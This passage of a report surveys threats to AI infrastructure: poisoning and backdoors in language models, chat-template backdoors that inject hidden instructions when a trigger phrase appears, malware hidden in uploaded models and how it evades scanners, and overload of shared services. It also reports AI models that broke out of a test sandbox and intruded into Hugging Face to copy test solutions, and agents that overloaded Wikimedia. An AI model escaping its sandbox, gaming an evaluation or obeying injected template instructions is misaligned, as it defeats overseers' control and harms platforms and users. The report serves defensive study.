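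They also built a simplified model that they could solve exactly, in which the exponent depends on how much clean data covers each feature. Plentiful clean examples dilute the poison, but when there are only a few, a single poisoned example can dominate. In one version, the exponent is 1 when clean examples are plentiful, so halving the poison halves the damage. With few clean examples it is 0.5, and halving the poison reduces the damage by only 29%. If language models behave similarly, poison would do the most harm on subjects with little clean text, but nobody has tested this.

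Damaging a model's general performance takes far more poisoned data than planting a backdoor, because the poison has to change how the model handles ordinary text, and nearly all of the training data counteracts that change. If C and a were both 1, the 0.00016% that planted a backdoor in the largest of Souly and colleagues' models would raise perplexity on clean text by 0.00016%, too little to notice. This is consistent with their own tests, in which a poisoned Pythia model's scores on eight standard benchmarks differed from the original's by at most 1 percentage point.

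The share of bad data also matters for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow type of bad example starts to behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this appeared only when the bad share of 6,000 fine-tuning examples reached a threshold between 25% and 75%, so a few hundred planted pages would be far too few.

### Tests of the result in 2026

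Several experiments from 2026 support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden calls to a tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, however little clean data there was, and success became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, in which it varied a hundredfold.

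Other backdoors needed much less corrupted data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the training set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that people train and share as add-ons to a model. An adapter for a model of 1.5 billion parameters needed 23 poisoned examples, and one for a model of 7 billion needed 15 or fewer. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" as the clean data grow if the behaviour and training method stay the same, but 250 is not a universal threshold.

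*Phantom Transfer* (2026) contradicts the rule. Its experiments used poison meant to make a model mention a chosen subject. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked just as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, so doubling the number of poisoned examples while keeping their share at 40% did not make the attack more effective. This kind of poison may act more like a general shift than like a backdoor, but it is hard to tell from only two dataset sizes.

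A few hundred documents may not be enough to teach a model anything complicated. Gibberish and a change of language are about the simplest behaviours an attacker could want. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests a harder one, misbehaviour by an agent, by planting poisoned text in 100 billion tokens of pretraining data for a 4-billion-parameter model. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, and after all the later training on clean data, the model misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of the prompts that contained the trigger. With 0.01% or 0.0005% poisoned, the figure was at most 1.4%. The smallest share is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough for gibberish. Each setting was run only once, but the results are a good reason not to apply the 250-document figure to complex attacks.

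It is also unclear how often a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues tested only a rough imitation of that process, in which they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate dropped below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero in Pythia. *Sequential Data Poisoning* reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Even a 7% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

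A low rate of bad answers after training on good behaviour can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that was trained to write insecure code and then trained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It gave almost no bad answers in the standard test, but when the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding data, it again gave a substantial number of bad answers to two of the eight questions.

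All of these models were either smaller than today's largest or poisoned during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The largest model Souly and colleagues trained has 13 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, larger models showed no sign of resisting poison better. I would be surprised if the required number of poisoned examples rose sharply beyond that range, but nobody has published an experiment that tests this in the largest models.

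At least one case has been reported outside the laboratory. In *AI Integrity*, a report on hidden tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek R1 was later trained on it, and that users could then get past the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and they do not say how much text it took.

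### Screening training data for poison

If a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to change a model, the obvious defence is to find them before training. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this gets harder as datasets grow, because the poisoned documents make up a smaller share of the data. Suppose that a dataset of 260 billion tokens consists of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that 250 of these are poisoned. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250, and would have to read about three million to have a 95% chance.

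Software can scan all the training data, but it needs criteria for detecting poison. The best-known poisoning result uses several hundred random tokens in a row, which are some of the easiest poison to filter out because their perplexity is extremely high. Even then, a strict filter would also discard useful material, because real web pages are full of odd strings such as serial numbers and broken code. A German translation after a trigger looks like normal text, and the trigger can look normal too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists combinations of ordinary terms, dates and the names of particular tools among the possible triggers.

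Some poisoned data contains nothing objectionable. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

A more careful auditor might train a small test model on a suspicious batch and see whether it misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed one way this test can fail in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no words, and a second copy of the original model trained on them never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

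They saw the same pattern in three quite different settings:

| Poisoned training data | Behaviour after the trigger | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to speak German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names that fell out of use after the 19th century | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a grading rule | Gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
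| Pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reads other digits with the patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The explanation is that in the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together. Nothing in the data indicates which of the two goes with German, and the smallest adjustment ties German to the task. An ordinary conversation does not involve that task, so no German appears. The clean lists have the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only thing that distinguishes the two groups. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula:

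L = 1 / (1 + k₂/n_p + k₂/(k₁ + q × n_c))

L is the strength of the hidden behaviour when the trigger appears, n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants k₁ and k₂ represent how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of k₁ = 50 and k₂ = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while unrelated ones leave it at 0.03.

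An auditor who tests a batch by itself and finds nothing therefore cannot declare it safe. Testing it together with the rest of the data would be better, but that takes much more work and has to be repeated whenever the rest changes. When the researchers removed the names from every prompt, German answers fell to zero in all nine versions they tried, which suggests that developers could protect a model by stripping out templates and tags that reveal where each example came from. This would take little effort, but Clarke and colleagues have not tested it as a defence, and on ordinary web pages nobody would know which features to remove.

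No one knows how common the effect is outside these experiments. The language models were small, the researchers made the poisoned data themselves, and they tested fine-tuning but not pretraining. Their German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, a share of 0.5%, thousands of times the share in the 250-document result. One of the two models also learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, which the formula does not explain.

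Checking a model's internal features may give an earlier warning than testing its answers. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, an internal feature associated with bad behaviour became active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on tests for misalignment. A developer could monitor such features during training, but only for types of bad behaviour whose internal signs researchers have already identified.

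Screening each item separately can also miss attacks that do not involve training data. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied files that people download along with a model, including a wrapper (a script that prepares the user's question and formats the answer) and a settings file that the script reads. They made a pair that looked harmless when inspected separately but, when used together, changed the answers of all fifteen models they tried. The attack left the model and its training data untouched, so screening the data would not have found it. However, the attack stays inactive unless someone also supplies a secret key on the machine where the model runs, and an outsider who can only upload files may have no way to do that.

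## Harmful files uploaded to hosting platforms

Arif and colleagues could attack a model through its script and settings file because software follows such files as instructions. Hosting platforms keep each model or dataset in a folder called a repository, which usually contains files of this kind as well as the model's numbers or the data.

| Part of the upload | What software does with it | What a malicious version can do |
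|---|---|---|
| Weights (the trained parameters) in pickle format | Follows the steps in the file to rebuild the model | Run a program on the machine that loads it |
| Model configuration | Runs any Python files it names, if the user allows this | Run a program on the machine that loads it |
| Dataset configuration | Finds and reads the rows of the dataset | Expose or take over the server that reads it |
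| Chat template | Builds the text the model reads before each reply | Add hidden instructions to the conversation |

Pickle is a Python format that saves an object together with the steps for rebuilding it. A program that opens a pickle file normally carries out those steps, whatever they are. A language model takes its input as one long string of text and has no built-in way to tell who is speaking. A chat template turns a conversation into that string and marks which parts come from the user. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops.

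An attacker can use harmful files to attack the platform, attack the people who download them, or change how a model behaves. The platform is at risk as soon as its servers open an upload, even if nobody downloads it. People who download the file are at risk once it reaches their machines. An attacker who only wants the model to give wrong answers does not need to break into any machine, so there is no malware for a virus scanner to detect.

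### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets so that visitors can browse and search them. In July 2026, an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, and one of these servers tried to read it.

The dataset's configuration pointed to files on the worker instead of to web addresses. The worker checked web addresses against a list of permitted ones but not local paths, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. It therefore returned its own files, including its source code and the secret keys it used to reach other services, as if they were rows of data. The intruder later hid template code in a configuration. Once the worker executed that code, the intruder could run any program there.

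Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that, over a weekend, the intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected more credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines that work together). The biggest step relied on an ordinary setup error that had given full administrator rights to one of the stolen credentials, which belonged to a connector that several clusters shared. Another stolen credential gave the intruder write access to the company's source code.

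Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions between 9 and 13 July. It published the details in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and Schneier (2026) quotes the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The total covers the whole campaign, including 3,779 actions on 9 July, when the intruder was still setting up a base on other companies' machines. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so the total is a better measure of the intruder's persistence than of the damage.

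Hugging Face found that nobody had altered its users' public models or datasets. The only customer files the intruder opened were five datasets that seem to contain tasks and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. Hugging Face also found no unauthorised changes to the source code, and its published packages still matched their expected hashes. The intruder created datasets and used them to carry stolen data out.

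The public data probably stayed intact because the intruder wanted something else, so its survival does not show that Hugging Face's defences protected it. An intruder with administrator rights and write access to source code could probably have altered a good deal. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, said that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud was a trial run that changed nothing.

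When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but did not know whose it was. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already revoked them, which was how OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the intrusion while looking for solutions to copy during a test of their hacking ability. The models had left their isolated test environment by exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

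OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the main intrusion to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset, so the incident also breached confidentiality. OpenAI and Hugging Face both have a stake in how people see the incident, but their accounts agree on the main events. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models did.

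Several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts during the attack, but their priority was too low for anyone to connect them in time. Serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face also closed both routes through the dataset reader, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. Workers can no longer reach the internal cloud service that issues credentials to machines.

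The investigators had to know which credentials the intruder had stolen before they could replace them. The intruder had scrambled its traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. Commercial AI models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face decoded the remaining secrets with GLM-5.2, an open model run on its own machines.

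### Programs hidden in models

Attackers have several ways to get a harmful program onto the machines of people who download models. The simplest is a script that users run themselves. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter with a description copied almost word for word from the original. The fake version's loading script fetched a program that steals passwords and other data from Windows machines, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026).

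The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that someone inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. If so, the download count does not reliably indicate how safe the file looked to experienced users or how many people it harmed.

A pickle file can do the same without a separate script. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a supposed language model that contained no weights, only a pickle file of about 10 kilobytes. Loading it would have given the attacker remote control of the user's machine. The model had been online for three days and had 108 downloads.

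According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's findings, an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, created the credential-stealing models that JFrog found on 24 November 2026. Nobody has identified the person who directed it. The first model contained three means of attack: its configuration named the attacker's Python files, two pickle files contained the same program, and its chat template was written to break out of the restricted environment in which templates should run.

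Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent triggered the program in a test on its own machine. The program sent the agent's access key, database password and task list to a repository on Hugging Face, which is how JFrog learned so much about the operation. All the stolen data left through the platform's normal upload function, so a company that blocks only unfamiliar servers would not have stopped it. A server that only runs models does not need to upload anything to Hugging Face, so its owner can block all uploads there.

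Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious ones (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). All five were in GGUF, a single-file format people often use to run models on their own computers. By the next day they had 2,428 downloads.

Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. A GGUF file begins with a header that lists where each part of the model is stored, and software reads only those parts. Mir2k had added a Windows program after the last part, where it does not affect the model. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the chat templates were harmless at first. On 26 November, four days after creating its repositories, the account replaced them with templates that made the model open every answer with a command.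 Pasting that command into a Windows terminal would extract and start the hidden program, which could then steal browser passwords, record from the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

The other three were identical copies of one model from an account called timdedid, and they targeted AI agents. Whenever the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the user had given the agent permission to run commands.

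Düzgün explains in the article that the "victims" in its title are downloads. One person can download a file several times, and loading one of these models does no harm by itself. Many of the 1,946 downloads from Mir2k were probably made before 26 November, when the templates were still clean. The number of people whose machines were infected is unknown and may be very small.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But Ollama, another source of downloadable models, still offered one of the timdedid files, with 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed from the file's hash that it was an exact copy.

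### Templates that change a model's answers

A malicious template can also do harm without a hidden program. In February 2026, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that it can give a model a backdoor while leaving the weights and training data untouched. The attacker downloads a genuine model, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and uploads the result. In simplified form, the altered template T′ works like this:

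T′(m) = π + T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Here m is the conversation, T is the original template, τ is the trigger phrase and π is the hidden instruction, which is placed before everything else the model reads. The two templates produce identical text unless the trigger is present. When it is, the model receives the hidden instruction as though it came from the operator, whose instructions models are trained to prioritise.

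Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families on 500 factual questions per condition. Their trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was used with the altered template, but barely changed when either was used without the other. The errors were hard to spot. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become "a medical doctor", when he had wanted him to become a priest.

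Other hidden instructions made the models insert a web address the attacker had chosen. This worked in about 90% of attempts when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when the model had to encode it.

The results for agents are more worrying, because an agent can act on the instruction. In all four trials with the trigger, a shopping agent sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with one model, 69% with another and 19% with a third. The third model often ran out of space while reasoning, or reasoned only about the user's task, but it did not explicitly refuse, so its low rate is not a sign of safety.

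Defences that filter what an agent reads from emails and web pages did not help, because the template adds its instruction before the agent reads any of them. Adding a warning to the model cut the attack's success rate on a second benchmark from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its legitimate tasks.

### What scanners check and miss

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of these models to Hugging Face, and they passed all of the platform's automatic checks. The published evidence is a screenshot of one completed scan with no warnings. The platform ran four kinds of scan, which checked for known malware, dangerous pickle files, problems in model formats and vulnerabilities in compiled programs. A chat template is ordinary text and programming logic, so it contains nothing that these scans check for. The researchers later removed the models.

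Other attacks got past the scanners in different ways. When halaali198 found the fake Qwen2 model from March, every scanner had either passed it or still had it in a queue. The ARTEX agent's second model had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Mir2k put about half a megabyte of filler after one of its hidden programs, which defeats a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes of a file. It compressed the other program, which removes the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for. Because Mir2k changed its templates after uploading the models, a platform that inspected templates only once would have seen the harmless versions.

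A platform could scan for the typical structure of a template backdoor, in which the template searches the user's message for a particular phrase and then adds a system instruction. Fogel and colleagues say that such a scan would have caught both altered files in their evaluation, but that an attacker could disguise the logic, for instance by encoding the trigger phrase. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper was written.

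Düzgün scanned 572,184 templates without running them and found five real attacks that the platform had missed. There may be more, since a well-disguised template might have passed this scan too.

Comparing each template with the developer's original is more reliable, but it also flags every legitimate change, and many organisations customise their templates. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Reviewers may therefore be able to check them all by hand, approve the harmless ones and then review only new versions.

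Scanners also flag many files that are unsafe but not necessarily malicious. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models in more than 5,000 projects. One popular text classifier, flagged because of its pickle file, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects.

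In the code they analysed, Nguyen and colleagues found no case in which a developer checked where a model came from or removed its unsafe parts before loading it. This suggests that warnings on a platform's website have little effect on developers who write a model's name into a program and never visit its page again. The findings do not show that thousands of projects have been attacked, because a flagged format shows only what a file could do, and a model's name in code does not prove that anyone loaded the dangerous file.

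### Designs that limit what an upload can do

The safetensors format removes some of these risks without any scanning. It stores only a model's weights, as numbers, and a description of how they are arranged, so loading a file does not run code from it. The loader also rejects any file whose declared contents do not fill it exactly, so a program cannot be added at the end. Software for GGUF could make a similar check, because the header already shows where the model's data end. Neither measure would stop a template backdoor, because models in the safetensors format also have chat templates, which are stored in a separate file.

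Software that loads models can block code by default. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has blocked pickle files like those in JFrog's case unless the user turns the protection off. Python files named in a configuration run only if the user allows remote code. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that developers often bypass such protections. If a model needs its own code to work, a developer can read the code and then download only that exact version of the repository. This also protects against a later swap like Mir2k's, provided the first version was clean.

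A platform that shows the contents of uploaded files has to open files from strangers. It can assume that any upload might take over the worker that reads it, so it can give that worker no secrets and no route to internal systems, and reset it after each job. With these limits, the intruder would have gained far less from the malicious dataset in July. Setting them up takes some engineering, because the worker still needs permissions to fetch files and return results, and an intruder can use each of those permissions.

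Credentials that expire after a few minutes are less useful to a thief, but only if the thief cannot renew them. In July, the intruder used a stolen machine identity to request new credentials. It also found the key Hugging Face used to sign them, so it could make its own. Platforms therefore need to combine short lifetimes with narrow rights and with signing keys that workers cannot read. Narrow rights would probably have helped most in July, when one shared credential gave access to several clusters.

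Template backdoors are harder to prevent by design. Running templates in a restricted environment stops them from taking over the machine, and would have stopped the ARTEX agent's template from doing so. But it does not stop them from inserting hidden instructions, because templates are meant to add text to a conversation. GGUF files also usually circulate without digital signatures, so users cannot easily tell whether someone has changed the template since the developer released it. Anyone who runs a model locally can replace the file's template with one they have reviewed. They can also use a separate machine, without access to their passwords and accounts, for agents that run commands, which limits what an attacker can steal through a hidden instruction.

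## Overloading shared services and keeping them reachable

An attacker can disable a shared service by sending it more work than it can finish, so other users' requests wait or fail. The attacker doesn't need to upload or change anything.

### Four ways to exhaust a service

The simplest way to overload a shared service is to fill its internet connection with junk traffic. If a dataset host has a connection of 10 gigabits a second, 10,000 hijacked home devices that each send 1 megabit a second will fill it. Faster servers do not help, because the congestion occurs before the traffic reaches them. A network provider further upstream has to discard the junk, which is one reason small sites rely on large companies for protection. Ordinary downloads can also fill the connection in the other direction, as when 500 people each download a dataset at 20 megabits a second.

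An attacker with little bandwidth can overload a server by requesting pages that take a lot of computing to produce. A server can send the same front page to thousands of visitors from memory, but it has to compute the results of a new search. Suppose a processor needs 10 milliseconds for an ordinary page and half a second for a search. It can serve 100 ordinary pages a second but only two searches, so a single laptop can send enough searches to keep it fully busy.

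*Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports that the libraries of the University of North Carolina received about 15 searches containing the words "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024, and 11,329 on 4 December alone, from thousands of internet addresses. The December searches averaged one every eight seconds, too few to stop a server, but the bots were presumably trying many other combinations of words as well.

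A service that runs a language model can also be overloaded by a few requests for very long answers. The model generates its answer one token at a time, so an answer of 20,000 tokens takes at least 100 times as much work as one of 200. A free service that can generate 2,000 tokens a second across all users could finish ten short answers a second, but only one long answer every ten seconds. Attackers therefore look for prompts that make the model write or reason at great length. Limiting the number of requests hardly helps, because the attacker needs so few. The operator can cap the length of each answer and limit tokens instead of requests, though this also restricts people who need a long answer.

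Some services also depend on human reviewers, who check papers, uploads or edits. Someone who submits enough junk can keep them from reviewing anything else. On Wikipedia, a wave of crude vandalism just before a snapshot is taken might keep editors so busy that they miss a subtler false edit until afterwards.

### How a queue turns into an outage

A service usually becomes slow well before it fails. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, a single server handles them in order, and the time each one takes also varies at random. The mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is then

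T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the capacity and λ is the load, both in requests per second. The formula holds only while the load is below the capacity. For a capacity of 100 requests a second, it gives these times:

| Load (requests per second) | Mean time |
|---|---|
| 60 | 25 milliseconds |
| 95 | 200 milliseconds |
| 99 | 1 second |
| 100 or more | No limit: the queue never clears |

Raising the load from 60 to 95 requests a second makes the service eight times slower, and adding four more makes it another five times slower. Real services have many servers and drop requests that have waited too long, so their figures differ, but they also slow down sharply near full capacity.

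A burst of traffic also leaves a backlog. If a server can handle 100 requests a second and 150 a second arrive for three minutes, the queue grows by 50 a second and reaches 9,000. When the load falls back to 60 a second, the server clears the backlog at 40 a second, which takes another three minutes and 45 seconds. Visitors who reload a slow page add more requests to the queue.

Restarting the server does not help while the traffic continues. Weinberg's report includes a chart from an institution whose server was running at under 25% capacity until bots drove it to 100% shortly before 12:20. After staff restarted it, the server came back at about 12:37 and went straight to 100% again. The load returned to normal only when the bots left, by 12:55.

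Operators often get little warning. Weinberg told The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that the first swarm of bots might raise a server's load from 15% to 35%, which nobody notices, and a later one might raise it to 90%, when things start to break. This fits the formula, which gives a server with a capacity of 100 requests a second a mean time of 12 milliseconds at 15% load, 15 milliseconds at 35% and 100 milliseconds at 90%.

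### Deliberate attacks and careless scraping

In 2023, a badly behaved bot tried to copy in bulk the text of documents scanned by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that preserves web pages and books, and briefly interrupted access to the site worldwide. The archive suffered a far worse incident in autumn 2024, this time a malicious cyberattack. Amell (2025), an analysis of AI bots and open scholarship, quotes James MacGregor of the Canadian Research Knowledge Network on both incidents. The archive never linked the 2023 bot to an AI company, though MacGregor thinks its behaviour is consistent with such a link.

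Weinberg attributes most of the trouble that bots cause museums and libraries to indifference rather than malice. One respondent said, "If they wanted us dead, we'd be dead." The people who run the bots want the data, and a swarm of bots leaves once it has collected them, usually within minutes or an hour or two. One institution estimated that it had one such incident a day, lasting about three minutes.

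It can be hard to tell scraping from a deliberate attack by the traffic alone. In November 2024, Bridget Almas listed some differences in an early warning to a library technology discussion group. For instance, scrapers' traffic slows when the site goes down, and they do not try to break in. But a deliberate attacker can also work in short bursts, and the load on the server that restarted at 12:37 did not ease after it had been down.

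Readers lose access to the site whatever the motive, but the motive matters to the operator because someone who only wants the data may accept an easier way to get it. Some institutions have also had success complaining to the bot's owner or, more often, to the cloud company whose machines it used. An attacker has no reason to cooperate, so the remaining options are to filter the traffic and perhaps prosecute whoever sold the attack.

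AI agents can cause the same harm while doing another task. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that agents operated by OpenAI had sent its servers millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, a public search tool for Wikimedia's database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) says the traffic may have contributed to an outage in May in which half of outside queries timed out. Wikimedia has not established that the agents caused the outage.

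Most of this traffic looks like data collection, but some of it went further. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that agents also tried and failed to use a public note-taking tool to fetch data from other websites. An operator who sees such traffic may have to deal with both a scraper and an intruder.

During the May outage, six servers also returned data more than 20 hours old. Someone who queried one of them could have received false information that an editor had corrected that morning, so a service with outdated data can lose integrity as well as availability.

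### How common the problem is

The most widely quoted figure comes from an April 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) of its members, who run online archives of research, usually at universities. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports that the survey received 66 responses, including 44 from Canada, the United States and Europe and only two from Africa.

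Amell writes that over 90% of the 66 respondents had problems with aggressive bots that led to slow service or complete outages. Knowledgespeak, a news service for publishers, says that over 90% regularly encountered AI bots, often more than once a week, and that many reported disruption. The two accounts probably describe the same answers. Knowledgespeak's is more cautious and the safer reading, and it treats the 90% as the share that regularly encountered bots, not the share that had outages.

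The share among all archives is probably lower. COAR (2025) introduced the survey by saying that bots can cause outages and that a task force on the subject was coming, so archives with bot problems had more reason to answer.

Weinberg surveyed galleries, libraries, archives and museums for the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University's law school. The lab circulated a few short questions on professional mailing lists in April 2025, received 43 responses from Europe, North America and Oceania, and followed up with 17 interviews, eight of them by email. Of the 43 institutions, 39 had noticed more traffic. Of those, 27 blamed bots for all or part of the increase, seven thought bots might be responsible, three did not, and two could not tell.

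Some of the 27 institutions that Weinberg presents as blaming AI training bots may have meant bots of any kind. The survey mentioned AI in its title and introduction, but the question asked only about "bot traffic". Weinberg also acknowledges a strong response bias and calls attributing traffic more art than science, partly because common tools for counting visitors leave out bots by default. One institution counted a million visits in March 2025, then 125,000 after removing suspected bots.

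The survey is more informative about what happens to the affected sites than about how many there are. One collection normally has about 500 visits a day, but roughly once a month it gets around 10,000. That many visits may take a small museum offline, though a large one might not notice them. Seven of the 43 institutions were taking no measures against bots, and some institutions that had detected bots saw no real effect on their service.

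Wikimedia has better data because it can analyse its own traffic. In slides for a 2025 meeting of the IETF, which develops internet standards, Wikimedia reported that bots account for 35% of its page views but 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. This traffic consists of requests that its caches, which store copies of popular pages, cannot answer and pass on to a main data centre. If both figures covered the same requests, a bot's page view would be about 3.4 times as likely to be resource-intensive as a person's.

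These figures have weaknesses too. Wikimedia's staff identified bots largely by whether a visitor ran JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive. This method misses bots that use a real browser and counts as bots some people who have turned JavaScript off. It also doesn't show why the bots' owners want the data.

Wikimedia's bandwidth use for images and other multimedia rose by 50% between January 2024 and spring 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Web crawlers are draining Wikipedia’s resources and infrastructure capacity*. In a post republished by The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, Wikimedia attributes the rise mainly to programs that collect openly licensed images for AI models. Higher baseline traffic leaves less capacity for the surges in human traffic that follow big news. Open-source software projects have had similar trouble with aggressive crawlers, according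 to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia* (2025).

### Overloaded reviewers at arXiv

Human reviewers can become overloaded even without an attacker. arXiv is a free site where researchers, including many in AI, post papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators check submissions. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five papers, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years (Avasthi, 2026).

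AI tools have sped up writing papers much more than moderating them. arXiv lets authors use these tools if they disclose it and the paper meets its standards, but many of the new papers fall short of those standards. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time. This can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. arXiv relies on volunteers with specialist knowledge, so it cannot add moderators as quickly as a website can rent more servers.

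Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. arXiv had already stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, and in May 2026 it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

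Submissions still rose in October, the cap's first month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of about 2.8% over the previous two years. However, one month is too short a trial, and submissions vary with the academic year. The total is also a poor measure of the cap's success. If fewer papers now come from the most prolific submitters, moderators may have an easier job even with more papers overall. The time honest authors wait would be a better test.

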